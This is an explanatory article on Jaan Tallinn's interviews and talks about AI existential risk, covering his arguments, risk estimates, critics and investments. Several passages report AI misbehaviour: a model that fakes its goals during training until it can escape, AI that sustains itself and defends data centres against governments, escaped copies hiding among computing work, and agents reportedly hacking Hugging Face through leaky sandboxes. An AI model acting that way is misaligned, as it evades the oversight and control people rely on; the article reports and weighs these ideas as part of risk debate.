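# Jaan Tallinn's interviews, podcasts and talks on AI risk

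## Who Jaan Tallinn is and where he has spoken about AI

Jaan Tallinn, born in Soviet Estonia in 1972, is a programmer and investor who has argued since about 2009 that advanced AI could end human control of the future. He trained in theoretical physics, ran a computer games company for ten years, and then helped build Kazaa, a file-sharing program from 2000, and Skype, an internet calling service from 2003. People who introduce him often say that Kazaa accounted for half of all internet traffic at its peak. On physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Manifold, Tallinn remembered a co-founder claiming 60 percent, a figure he found plausible, though he did not know where the co-founder got it. eBay bought Skype in 2005 for $2.5 billion, and most later audiences know Tallinn for his work on it.

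In 2007 or 2008, while still at Skype and looking for something to do next, Tallinn came across the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who was warning about self-improving machines on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. There were about a thousand essays, mixed in with another author's posts and long comment threads. Tallinn wrote software that put them in date order, showed him which links to click, and cut each thread where Yudkowsky stopped replying. He then sent Yudkowsky a cold email, and the two met in 2009. Tallinn went to the meeting to look for flaws in the arguments and found none, he recalled in *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, an April 2023 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He gave some money, but thought it mattered more to repeat the arguments to people who wanted "some brand behind the person who is making the arguments".

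Tallinn persuaded the philosopher Huw Price that AI risk was important, and with the astronomer Martin Rees they founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. The physicist Max Tegmark needed less persuading, and he and Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute in the United States. London Futurists' *The AI suicide race, with Jaan Tallinn*, a 2023 podcast episode, dates the Centre to 2012 and the Institute to 2014. The episode also covers the principle that "arguments screen authority", meaning that once a listener can check an argument, the speaker's standing should no longer count. Tallinn himself was useful because many people will not check an argument until someone they have heard of vouches for it. He has also sat on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, as Palladium's *Digital Salon with Jaan Tallinn* notes, and he invested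 early in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic.

### The terms he uses

An AI model learns from data in a *training run*, an expensive computation done before anyone uses the model. *Compute* is the computing power used to train and run models, and a *frontier model* is among the most capable at the time. *Alignment* means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. In Palladium's *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’* (2019), the interviewer spoke of building something that would create the kind of future people want, and Tallinn answered that this was "pretty much the definition of aligned AI". They were discussing *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, a system that can learn and reason about anything humans can. Tallinn added that a machine might become dangerous well before it was fully general.

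An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future. Tallinn ranks AI first among these risks and synthetic biology second in the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021). He puts "unknown unknowns" third, because nobody thought of AI or synthetic biology as a risk a hundred years ago, and the next century may well produce another such risk.

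*Recursive self-improvement* is the use of AI to build more capable AI, which then does the same. Tallinn told Hsu in 2026 that the mundane version already exists, with coding agents writing software that helps to train their successors. *Self-sustaining AI* is Tallinn's own term for AI that can maintain and extend its infrastructure without human help. A recursively self-improving system might not be self-sustaining, since it could improve its own software very fast and still depend on people for chips and electricity.

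Tallinn calls the current way of making models *summon and tame*, in which a company trains a model without knowing what it will be able to do and then tries to constrain it. The *pause letter* is the open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. A *moratorium*, the word used in reports of his latest interview, is a halt on training new models while people keep using the existing ones (Daily Baltic, *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction*, 2026).

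### From the Singularity Summit to the BBC

Tallinn gave one of his first talks on the subject around 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference about the prospect of machines overtaking human intelligence. He later returned to give a cartoon-illustrated lecture on metaphysics, and the moderator welcomed him "back". An audience member in 2026 dated that lecture to 2013, but the heading of its transcript, *Why Now?* (Tallinn, 2012), places it at the 2012 summit.

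Tallinn began the lecture by observing that if computers will soon design better computers and go on to transform the universe (the "singularity"), then anyone alive in the 21st century lives at an absurdly special moment. He compared this to winning a lottery. Someone who wins at odds of one in ten should be glad, but someone who wins at odds of 10 to the power of minus 60 should assume they have misunderstood the rules. He suspected that people misunderstand how many 21st centuries there are. He assumed that the universe is computable and that a mind is an algorithm, so simulated experiences count along with physical ones when someone asks how typical their life is. He then supposed that superintelligences, minds far beyond the human, exist in regions too far apart for any signal to pass between them. They could still get to know one another through simulation. To find partners worth talking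 to, they would search through the histories that might have produced such minds, computing any shared past only once and branching from there. Most moments in such a tree lie near the tips. With two continuations at every step, for example, a single beginning has 1,024 endings after ten steps. Advanced civilisations would therefore simulate the years just before a singularity far more often than other years, so nobody should be surprised to be living in them.

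Tallinn pointed out one weakness himself. In an infinite multiverse every experience occurs infinitely often, so one can pair the rare ones with the common ones and neither group is larger. He replied that people lose lotteries more often than they win them, so frequency must matter somehow. The branching creates another problem. If simulated moments multiply exponentially towards the end, the typical observer should live in the last days before the singularity, but the audience in 2012 was at least years away from it. Tallinn offered the idea as a hypothesis, and his case about the danger of AI does not depend on it. He warned against acting on it, since the simulators presumably care how things turn out and some copies of each person live in the physical world. In 2026 he called the talk the most fun presentation he had ever given.

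Interviewers in the next few years also asked Tallinn about his ideas. In *Existential Risk*, a conversation for John Brockman's website Edge, Tallinn (2015) said he chose this cause over inequality or global warming because people should work where their own marginal impact is highest, and he could make no significant difference on those two problems. CSER's *Jaan Tallinn on thinking from first principles* highlighted another passage of the interview, in which he borrowed Elon Musk's distinction between thinking in metaphors, which is quick and imprecise, and reasoning from first principles, which is slow and painful. That summer he spoke to Vikas Shah of the website Thought Economics, alongside a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, according to CSER's *The Vulnerability of Man* (2015). In *Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on AI and the Singularity*, Danaylov (2016) interviewed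 him for 75 minutes on subjects ranging from DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo to the chances of surviving a singularity.

Tallinn's talks became more practical around 2017, when he proposed what he called preference discovery at a conference in Asilomar, California. Researchers would use AI to work out which incentives society should design for, whereas companies and politicians use it to serve the incentives they already have. In 2018 he spoke at Effective Altruism Global, a conference about how to do the most good with one's time and money. He told the moderator, Nathan Labenz, that he missed having a single crisp idea of what might go wrong. He looked for a bug in each new argument, as a programmer would, and gave the argument some probability if he found none. So many arguments had passed this test that he had become less certain what the danger looked like.

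The pause letter was then the main topic of his 2023 interviews. On London Futurists, he discussed the usual objections, including what China would do and why the letter asked for six months. On his podcast The Trajectory, Dan Faggella instead asked him which futures with AGI are worth wanting. Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn*, the second of his three conversations with Hsu, covered his investments, cybersecurity and policy. In the third, Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, which Hsu's team recorded in Berkeley in April 2026, Tallinn said his work had changed. For the first ten years he had talked to philosophers about abstract ideas and found it fascinating. Now it was "just a job", and he spent much of it with politicians who did not understand what was going on.

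| Date | Venue | Interviewer | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2010 | Singularity Summit | (talk) | What to do after Skype |
| 2012 | Singularity Summit | (talk) | "Why Now?" |
| April 2015 | Edge | John Brockman | Reasoning about existential risk |
| August 2015 | Thought Economics | Vikas Shah | Humanity's vulnerability |
| April 2016 | Singularity Weblog | Nikola Danaylov | Progress in AI, speed of takeoff |
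| About 2017 | Asilomar conference | (talk) | Preference discovery |
| 2018 | Effective Altruism Global, San Francisco | Nathan Labenz | How his view of AI risk widened |
| July 2019 | Palladium | Unnamed | Compute, alignment, incentives |
| 2020 | Effective Altruism Global | Unnamed | No transcript |
| 2020 | Manifold, first conversation | Steve Hsu | Covid-19 and existential risk |
| June 2020 | Palladium digital salon | Wolf Tivy, Ash Milton | The frontier of AI research |
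| April 2021 | Future of Life Institute podcast | Lucas Perry | Coordination; AI as delegation |
| April 2023 | The Cognitive Revolution | Nathan Labenz | The pause letter, near-term danger |
| 2023 | London Futurists | David Wood, Calum Chace | Objections to a pause |
| Undated | The Trajectory | Dan Faggella | Futures with AGI |
| Between 2020 and 2026 | Manifold, second conversation | Steve Hsu | Investments, security, policy |
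| April 2026 | Manifold, third conversation | Steve Hsu, John Greer | Self-sustaining AI, the race |
| December 2026 | BBC, *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* | BBC | A moratorium on training |

### Recordings, a film and the quality of the evidence

The Future of Life Institute's July 2023 *Special* is a second release of the Cognitive Revolution episode. Labenz asks the questions in both, and the 19 chapters from the "emerging danger paradigm" to the last one, on brain implants, each begin 76 or 77 seconds earlier in the institute's version. Two separate conversations would not match that closely for well over an hour. The Cognitive Revolution version has a different opening and an advertisement, which probably explain the gap.

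The third Manifold conversation was partly material for a documentary that Hsu was making with the writer John Greer and the AI researcher Lei Huang. Manifold's *Machine God* confirms the film's title and makers. The makers' fundraising page, Manifund's *Machine God documentary film*, lists Tallinn among the people they interviewed, along with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, though he may not appear in the final cut. As of August 2026 the film was unreleased, but the makers had finished shooting, had sent a rough cut to the Sundance and SXSW festivals, and were raising money for sound, colour and titles.

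Most of the record consists of long, friendly conversations. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which is one of his interviewers. Labenz told his listeners he hoped the episode would show that people who want a pause are not merely Luddites, and Hsu opened the second Manifold conversation by suggesting that his guest might be the world's greatest AI investor. Hosts sometimes raise sceptical objections, as Hsu did in 2026 when he said people can simply switch the machines off, but he presented this as the view of an imagined businessman from an older industry. These recordings are very good evidence of what Tallinn believes and how he puts it, because he has an hour or more to qualify what he says, but they are much weaker evidence of how his arguments hold up against an opponent who knows the field.

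The 2026 Manifold transcript misspells Tallinn's name throughout, turns "AI safety" into "AI city", and attributes to him a remark about growing up in communist China that one of the film-makers made. More seriously, it attributes to Greer the statement that "people will not live very long now", which is plainly Tallinn's answer to a question about his main concern. Tallinn's meaning is usually clear from the context, but it is not safe to quote a striking phrase from the transcript without checking who said it.

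Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, and The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI* (2026) report the BBC interview second-hand, and Daily Baltic relayed the Estonian broadcaster ERR's account of the BBC's report. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years*, names the programme and dates the remarks to 5 December. That was a Saturday and the programme airs on Sundays, so the BBC had probably released extracts in advance. The accounts also differ in how strongly Tallinn states the risk. In The Brussels Times, he warns that AI could lead to extinction within a few years unless governments act, while in Faisal's version he expects extinction if AI escapes human control.

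## Why he thinks AI could end human control

Tallinn argues that humans, rather than chimpanzees, decide what happens on Earth because humans are the more capable species. In April 2023 he told Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution that people are "working furiously to get rid of that advantage". He sees no reason for AI to stop improving at the human level. If it goes further, humans' roughly 100,000 years in charge may be about to end. He added that the four-billion-year history of life may be ending too, since an AI that took the solar system apart and rebuilt it might leave nothing alive to reproduce.

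Chimpanzees have survived human control of the planet, but Tallinn expects humans to fare worse under AI because they can live only in a narrow range of conditions. In his 2018 conversation with Labenz, he pointed out that a temperature change of a hundred degrees is tiny by astronomical standards but would kill everyone within minutes. A machine does not need the same air and temperature, so it would have no reason of its own to preserve them. He liked to call AI an environmental risk partly for diplomatic reasons, since governments that disagree about human rights all want a habitable planet.

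### Competence, delegation and unknown motives

Tallinn thinks many people confuse consciousness with competence when they think about AI. A chess program beats its opponent whether or not it experiences anything, and a system that plans better than people could take decisions out of their hands in the same way. He says many people instead expect AI to become smarter until it wakes up, after which it will be like another person and society will have to welcome it, perhaps with voting rights. On Manifold in 2026 he called this "just deluded thinking" and said it was especially common in Asia, a generalisation based on his own impressions over the years.

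He prefers to describe adopting AI as delegation. On the Future of Life Institute podcast in 2021, he defined AI as a non-human, automated decision-maker that keeps getting more competent. Whoever adopts it hands over decisions, and every manager has seen delegated work turn out differently from what they had in mind. The interviewer, Lucas Perry, objected that some systems only answer questions. Tallinn replied that even these decide which sources to consult and which result to put first, though he agreed that they are safer than systems that act on their own. He thought systems that contain no model of human beings, such as ones that predict chemistry, were safer still. A manager can usually take delegated work back, but Tallinn doubts that people could take decisions back from AI, partly because he reckons it would run between a million and a billion times faster than humans.

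When Labenz asked in 2023 which threshold worried him most, Tallinn chose the point at which people hand AI development over to AI. Once language models develop AI better than any human researcher can, he said, the most capable systems will appear "without any human help and possibly without any human consultation". Labenz mentioned that OpenAI and Anthropic planned to have AI systems supervise other AI systems. Tallinn considered that a separate issue, because a model that constrains another model is not designing its successor.

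Tallinn also argues that developers do not know which motives a model has after training. They adjust the model until its behaviour scores well, but many different sets of motives could produce that behaviour. In his words on The Cognitive Revolution, developers are "picking essentially random minds out from behavioral classes". He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and gave them habits that served it on the savannah, but no understanding of what they were being selected for. People in modern conditions therefore do many things that do not maximise their offspring. The case that scares him most is a system that recognises it is in training and acts out the desired goal until it can escape. Further tests might not expose such a system, since they also measure behaviour. However, "essentially random" is too strong, because the argument shows that several motives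 fit the same behaviour but not that they are equally likely or that many of them are dangerous.

Tallinn thinks AI has become less transparent with each change in how it is developed. In the 1980s programmers interviewed experts and wrote down their rules by hand, so anyone could see why a program had reached its answer. Later, developers trained networks on examples that people had labelled. Now they train a model on enormous amounts of unlabelled data, and it develops whatever skills help it predict the next piece of text. In 2026 Tallinn told Hsu that AI is "not built, it's being grown". Developers then try to tame the model, an approach he calls "summon and tame". He says taming works while the model is weak but may not work for much longer.

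### From a laboratory accident to self-sustaining AI

Tallinn was first persuaded by the idea of recursive self-improvement, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. In the version Tallinn gave Labenz in 2018, researchers are working on a system that learns how to learn, the system begins to improve its own learning, and suddenly nobody can turn it off. By then he also took seriously a slower, messier possibility, that deep learning might produce systems at or above human level that do not understand their own workings. Such systems could not quickly redesign themselves, but the world would still become unstable because humans would no longer be its best planners.

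In 2021 he still presented AI as the first of three great risks, partly because an engineered pathogen does not plan, and partly because a well-made AI could help with the other dangers, while solving those would not solve the AI problem. He also agreed with Perry's summary that the time left to humanity is measured in computer clock cycles. People who trained large models had told him that they saw no diminishing returns from adding compute. He would have taken diminishing returns as a sign that something fundamental was missing and that there was still time. Without that sign, he thought faster chips brought the danger closer.

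By April 2026 he had reduced his message to "no self-sustaining AI, please". When Hsu asked him on Manifold how a machine could improve itself beyond human control, Tallinn suggested imagining an AI company instead. The company gives more and more of its work to its own models and dismisses the people who did it. Eventually it replaces the chief executive too, and then it employs nobody but goes on developing AI as before. He argued that competition already pushes firms in this direction.

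He then extended the story to the whole economy. Robots replace the workers who build data centres, and other machines protect the sites from any government that might want to close them. Data centres outcompete farms for land. People without jobs matter less to the economy, so it becomes more profitable to serve machines and replace the remaining workers. Eventually, people may starve. Once AI can sustain itself, it may not need an economy. Grass grows without one, Tallinn said, and humans do not trade with ants or rabbits to get what they need.

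Tallinn thought this particular sequence was probably not very likely, because every added step makes a scenario less probable. He offered it because it is easy to follow. It doesn't require a malicious machine or a sudden leap in ability, but machines would have to take over mining, chip-making and power supply as well as office work, and governments would have to let it happen. Governments can tax the companies, support people without jobs and refuse permission to build on farmland. Tallinn himself gave two examples of people holding back a technology. Nobody built an industry on human cloning, although it might have been profitable, and governments worked hard to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. He also thought a system barely able to sustain itself, or to do massive damage, might act before a much stronger one existed, and events could then go quite differently from the theory.

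Self-improvement speeds up AI progress. Tallinn explained to Hsu that a process grows exponentially when its speed depends on how far it has already gone, as happens with infections when each patient infects others. AI now writes code and helps design the next chips, but chip factories still take time. A system that improved its own software inside one data centre would avoid that delay. Daily Baltic reports that he repeated the point in his BBC interview of December 2026, saying capabilities were growing exponentially because developers increasingly use AI to create more of them. The comparison with infections also suggests a limit, because epidemics slow down when they run short of people to infect. Self-improvement would likewise slow down if each gain became harder to find than the one before.

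### Pulling the plug

People have asked Tallinn for years why nobody could just turn a dangerous AI off. In 2021 he compared the problem to nuclear weapons and said the difficulty was coordination, since people join races because others have joined them and then cannot get out. In 2026 he questioned whether an off switch would still exist, not just whether people would be willing to use it. As an example, he told Hsu that humanity "kind of pulled the plug on COVID", but the virus is still going.

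The comparison with COVID works well for anything that copies itself in many places. Governments closed borders, schools and workplaces, but the virus survived because there was no single place to stop it. The comparison works less well for AI as it exists now. A virus copies itself using the cells of the people it infects, whereas a model needs advanced chips, electricity and people to repair both. Tallinn conceded that people can still shut AI down because it cannot maintain its own infrastructure. COVID therefore illustrates how hard it would be to stop a self-sustaining system, but it is not evidence that one will exist.

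In a middle case that Hsu suggested, escaped copies could hide among ordinary work in data centres worldwide. They would still depend on human engineers, so people could stop them in principle, but might have to shut down much of the world's computing to do it. The coordination problem that Tallinn described in 2021 would then matter as much as the technical one.

### The sceptics

In 2023 Tallinn named Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng as researchers who completely dismiss the risks. In 2026 one of the film-makers asked him again about LeCun, and about the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross. All three seemed able to follow the arguments but did not accept them. Tallinn was reluctant to psychoanalyse anyone, but suggested that some sceptics have money at stake, some cannot imagine a competent machine, and others, including good friends of his, have built a brand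 on dismissing the risks. He said he did not know LeCun's latest position.

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, was Meta's chief AI scientist, and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. He has long held that "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models) will not produce human-level AI. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in which he calls for systems that learn how the physical world works, plan their actions, and are "controllable and safe by design". He says in the talk that language models get their safety from fine-tuning (further training after the main run). NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026) summarises an interview in which he warned that the industry was heading for a "dead end".

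LeCun's complaint about fine-tuning is very similar to Tallinn's complaint about "summon and tame", but they disagree about how far language models can go. Tallinn told his Berkeley audience in April 2026 that he was uncertain, but would bet that the transformer, the design behind current language models, is enough, because he saw no sign of progress stopping. He also rejected the idea that intelligence needs hands and legs, because some people have been paralysed from birth. That only partly answers LeCun, who wants machines to learn about the physical world from video and other sensory input.

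That autumn, LeCun replied more directly to the fear of a takeover. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports from Seoul that he called it science fiction and said current AI was not smart enough to control humanity. He argued that, apart from mathematics and software development, AI reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, and that it advances gradually in many separate fields, so no superhuman system can suddenly appear and rule. With proper standards, he said, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft.

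Gradual progress is a good objection to the laboratory accident that worried Tallinn in 2018. It is a weaker objection to a company replacing its staff one at a time, although slow change would give people longer to react. The exception for software also matters a lot, because much of AI development, the work Tallinn most fears handing over, is writing software. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists the ability to accelerate AI research among the leaps that frontier models made in the previous year.

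Tallinn and LeCun also draw opposite conclusions from AI systems that have broken out of their restrictions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, without anyone directing them to. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes LeCun as saying, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He called their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, "leaky and horribly designed" and said such incidents are "totally preventable". In April, Tallinn had cited earlier escapes as a warning, arguing that people keep AI in check mainly by relying on its lack of certain abilities. LeCun may well be right about the cause of the July incident, but the failure of a badly made sandbox doesn't show whether engineers will be able to build ones that hold more capable systems.

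Tallinn's argument from training does not assume that intelligence itself produces a desire to rule. It rests on developers being unable to see which motives they have selected. Yann LeCun said in *Yann LeCun*, an older TIME interview, that "There's no correlation between being intelligent and wanting to take over", which answers people who do make that assumption. He thought designing guardrails for AI was somewhat like designing laws for people. Tallinn also expects some people to install bad motives on purpose. In 2023 he pointed to ChaosGPT, an early agent program with deliberately destructive goals, as proof that if somebody can do something really bad with AI, somebody will.

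Ng, who helped start Google Brain, is more dismissive still. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reports his view that extinction warnings are "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry stokes fear to gain publicity and shape regulation. In 2023 Ng put the chance of AI causing extinction at about one in ten million over a century. He and Tallinn both explain the opposing view by the interests of the people who hold it. They may be right about particular people, but that doesn't help to decide whether AI is dangerous.

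### The arithmetic of April 2023

In his Cognitive Revolution interview, Tallinn estimated that each new generation of models carries a 1 to 50 percent risk of a disaster that ends all life. By a generation, he meant a tenfold increase in the compute used for a training run. He took the geometric mean of the two figures, which is about 7 percent. He said the world could probably manage five or six more such increases before it ran short of compute, and "at that point, we are more likely dead than not".

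The conclusion does not follow from a 7 percent risk per step. If each step independently carries the same risk *p*, the total risk after *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 7 percent per step, the total is 30 percent after five steps and 35 percent after six, and it does not pass 50 percent until the tenth. To reach 50 percent, the risk per step would have to be about 13 percent over five steps or 11 percent over six.

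| Risk per tenfold step | After 5 steps | After 6 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (bottom of his range) | 5% | 6% | 10% |
| 7% (his geometric mean) | 30% | 35% | 52% |
| 12.5% (average, see below) | 49% | 55% | 74% |
| 50% (top of his range) | 97% | 98% | 99.9% |

His range supports the conclusion better than his midpoint does. A geometric mean is the middle of a range on a logarithmic scale, but the ordinary average is higher because large values pull it up. If every point on that scale between 1 and 50 percent is equally likely, the average is about 12.5 percent, and the total passes half at the sixth step. Tallinn did not make this calculation in the interview.

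The assumption that the steps are independent is also doubtful. Later models are more capable, so the risk may rise with each step. But if the risk per step is fixed but unknown, each safe step is evidence that it is low. With the same spread of possible values, the total risk is then about 40 percent after five steps and 43 percent after six, and it passes 50 percent at the ninth.

Tallinn said in 2023 that each tenfold step in compute was taking between 6 and 18 months. At that pace, companies would take between two and seven steps in the 44 months to December 2026, and no training run has ended in catastrophe. If the risk were 50 percent per step, the chance of surviving two steps would be 25 percent, and the chance of surviving seven would be under 1 percent. At 7 percent per step, the chances would be 86 and 60 percent. If companies have taken many steps, survival so far is therefore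 strong evidence against 50 percent, the top of his range, but it is hardly evidence against 7 percent. The calculation also counts only compute, so it leaves out the risk added when a company uses better methods to get a much more capable model without more compute.

Labenz asked whether the world had just survived a 7 percent risk with GPT-4. Tallinn said in hindsight he wanted to answer no, but he thought it would have been unreasonable to put the danger below 1 percent given what he knew beforehand.

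### His estimate in 2026

Three years later Tallinn no longer wanted to give an overall figure. He told the Manifold interviewers that he feared a self-fulfilling prophecy and did not want to sabotage his own efforts to lower the risk by giving a number. He did give a figure for what would happen if he stopped working on AI risk completely and spent his time dancing: "We are probably like 80, 80% doomed or something". He did not say how much difference he thinks his work makes. The figure also has no deadline and is not tied to compute, so it cannot show whether he has become more pessimistic since 2023.

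Other people who take the danger seriously have given lower numbers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent, Axios reports. The same article cites an estimate of 10 to 20 percent by Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun. These are estimates of extinction in the world as it is, while "doomed" in Tallinn's sentence could also cover a permanent loss of control, so the numbers may differ partly because they answer different questions. Tallinn's figure is still four times the top of Hinton's range, and he would have to believe his own work has an enormous effect for the two estimates to agree.

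On timing, Tallinn would commit only to "years, not decades" in April 2026. He said he was not 90 percent sure of any of his claims, and mostly deferred to *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast whose production he had supported. He gave a similar timeline in December, when he warned that extinction could come within a few years. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry, rejects such timelines in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He accepts that AI already does harm and carries many real risks, but he does not expect it to kill everyone by 2030, and he thinks constant talk of the end of the world has made those risks worse.

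## The race between AI companies and his money in them

The heads of several AI companies say publicly that the technology could go catastrophically wrong, but they keep building it. When one of the *Machine God* film-makers asked Tallinn about this in April 2026, he answered on Manifold that no company can slow the race by itself. If one slows down, it drops out of the race and the others carry on. He called this a game-theoretic situation. All the companies might prefer to slow down together, but each does better by continuing, whatever the rest do.

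Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, once had a plan for getting round this. As Tallinn describes it, DeepMind would build a "comfortable lead", stop at some point, and use the lead to make the situation safer. A company two years ahead, for example, could work on safety for two years before anyone caught up. The plan failed once OpenAI, and later Anthropic and xAI, joined the field. Researchers change employers and ideas spread, so the leading companies are never very far apart, and a lead of a few months leaves only a few months for safety work.

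The argument assumes the rivals keep going at the same speed. That is likely if they are chasing customers, because they will gain the ones a slower company loses. It is less likely if they are racing mainly to keep up with the leader. In the same conversation, Tallinn hoped that once one company held a model back, the pressure on the others would ease, so he does think a company acting alone can achieve something. His argument works better for a company that stops altogether than for one that delays a model by a few months.

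He put spending on AI infrastructure, including energy, at roughly $1 trillion a year, and spending on safety at less than $1 billion, though he said the second figure depends on what counts as safety. He had also heard that the war in Iran was holding up data centres planned for the Middle East and disrupting energy supplies. He welcomed the delay from a safety point of view. A shortage that hits all the companies at once slows the race without requiring any of them to drop out.

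### The four players

Tallinn sees the world as a four-player game between the AI companies, the US government, the Chinese government and everyone else. He thinks the companies have little free will, because they must release the best model as fast as they can to keep revenue and investment coming in. He considers the US government the most powerful of the four but "deeply conflicted", since almost all its economic and competitive advantage comes from the companies it would have to restrain.

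He knows much less about the Chinese government. Its statements about AI sound reasonable and adult to him, but he cannot tell what lies behind them, so he calls it "a bit of a joker". He does not count Chinese AI companies as players. He agreed with Hsu's suggestion that Beijing would find it natural to restrain them if its leaders came to believe that AI is dangerous.

The rest of the world has most of the planet's people and economic resources, which gives it bargaining power, but Tallinn says it is "asleep at the wheel". He thought the situation would change quickly if other countries became as alarmed about AI as Denmark was when the United States threatened to annex Greenland.

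Tallinn also quoted a friend's remark that the people who will decide the future of the world would fit in an elevator. This seems to contradict his view that the companies have little free will, unless their leaders have great power over everyone else but little room to move relative to one another. He also sees differences between the companies. He supposes that Hassabis spends much of his effort on Google's internal politics, that Sam Altman mostly runs OpenAI, and that Anthropic, with seven co-founders of fairly equal standing, works more by consensus. He admitted that he knew little about OpenAI and had not spoken to Altman for about two years.

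Tallinn's April description of the US government as unwilling to steer needs updating. By the time of his BBC interview in December, the government had blocked the public release of one of the most advanced models from Anthropic, one of the companies that give it its advantage. The Brussels Times reports that he called this a sign of progress, though he still thought governments had done little in practice.

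### Why leaders admit the danger

Tallinn is fairly sure that many company leaders believe what they say about existential risk, but he thinks they would have a reason to say it even if they did not. Many of their staff understand that AI could get out of control, and they would not see a leader as legitimate if he or she dismissed the idea. Admitting the risk therefore helps a company hire. As evidence that dismissing it costs money, he pointed to the billions that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had paid for AI researchers. He called this only "some evidence". It is weak evidence, because any company trying to catch up has to pay more for talent, whatever its leaders think about extinction.

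Some people inside the companies may not mind the danger. Hsu had heard rumours of a group who look forward to machines succeeding humanity, and Tallinn thought it reasonable to assume that 10 or 15 percent think this way. He recalled a fairly well-known AI researcher telling him not to worry, because humans are a "disposable species". The story shows that such people exist, but not how common they are.

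### Why he invests

People often ask Tallinn why he invests in AI companies if he is afraid of AI. In May 2024 he told Hsu on Manifold that he wanted a voice in the companies and to displace investors who do not care about safety. His main constraint was not to speed the companies up, so he was "always like a small investor".

He explained on The Cognitive Revolution that he began with DeepMind. He walked up to Hassabis at a conference, became an investor and eventually a board member, and then found it easier to get into other AI companies. He told founders that he was investing his own money and had no boss. He could therefore walk away from profit more easily than a venture capital firm, which answers to the people whose money it manages. For example, he would not push an uneasy founder into taking a defence contract. By 2023 he had about 180 investments. About half a dozen were in basic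 AI research, and he said he had made those for influence, not to make money. He thought very highly of one of them, Conjecture in London, because it put the danger of AI ahead of exciting commercial contracts.

Whether Tallinn's money speeds a company up depends on what the company could have raised without it. Suppose a company wants $100 million and other investors have offered $150 million. If Tallinn invests $20 million, he takes another investor's place and the company still raises $100 million. If the other offers total only $80 million, his $20 million displaces nobody and pays for extra compute or staff. He can therefore displace careless investors without speeding a company up only if it could have raised the full amount anyway. This is hardest to know in a company's first years, when he has made his best-known investments. Keeping his stake small reduces both the harm if he is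 wrong and his influence over the company.

### Anthropic's first round

Anthropic is the hardest case for the claim that Tallinn is always a small investor. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023) reports that he heard during the pandemic that Dario Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company, contacted him immediately, and led its $124 million first round. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) reports that Amodei was looking for investors in early 2021 and approached Tallinn among others. Both accounts could be true if the two men talked more than once. The second helps Tallinn's case a little, since a founder approaching several investors may well find the money elsewhere.

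Tallinn may have owned only a small part of Anthropic, but his role in funding it was significant, because a lead investor usually negotiates the terms and gives others the confidence to join. He has held sizeable stakes in other companies too. Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, found that Tallinn's investment company owned just under 9 percent of Faculty AI, a London firm that builds machine-learning systems for businesses and governments. Tallinn had also given Faculty cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 for work on making AI fairer and easier to understand. He argued that this work might also make it safer to deploy AI smarter than people. Kahn calls him an early backer of OpenAI as well, but Semafor reports that he offered to support its safety research and in the end put no money in.

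Tallinn told Semafor that he had been of two minds about Anthropic. He thought it was great to have a company focused on safety, but said "this is proliferation", because another competitor might speed up development. In his account of DeepMind's failed plan, he names Anthropic as one of the companies that ended DeepMind's hope of a comfortable lead. OpenAI had already been competing with DeepMind for years by 2021, but Tallinn helped fund another competitor.

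Tallinn turned down a seat on Anthropic's board. He told the film-makers in 2026 that he saw it as a conflict of interest that would interfere with his work with the Future of Life Institute. He wanted someone he trusted on the board and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hsu said he thought Tallinn had a permanent seat as a non-voting board observer, and Tallinn did not correct him.

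### "Plan A failed"

In April 2023 Tallinn told Semafor that his strategy had failed. Anthropic and other labs he had funded had not signed the pause letter, and he complained of a "dissonance" between worrying in private and avoiding any public step to address the problem. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company has a policy of not signing petitions.

Tallinn still called Anthropic "way more safety conscious than any of the labs that I've seen". He said it could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but waited to address safety concerns. But he did not think this justified the risk. He said the company was still "dealing with dangerous stuff" and added, "I'm not sure if anyone should be".

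Labenz had summed up Tallinn's pitch to founders as wanting them to listen to him if something important came up. The pause was plainly important to Tallinn, but the companies did not sign the letter calling for it. That does not prove he had no influence, since he may have affected smaller decisions that never became public.

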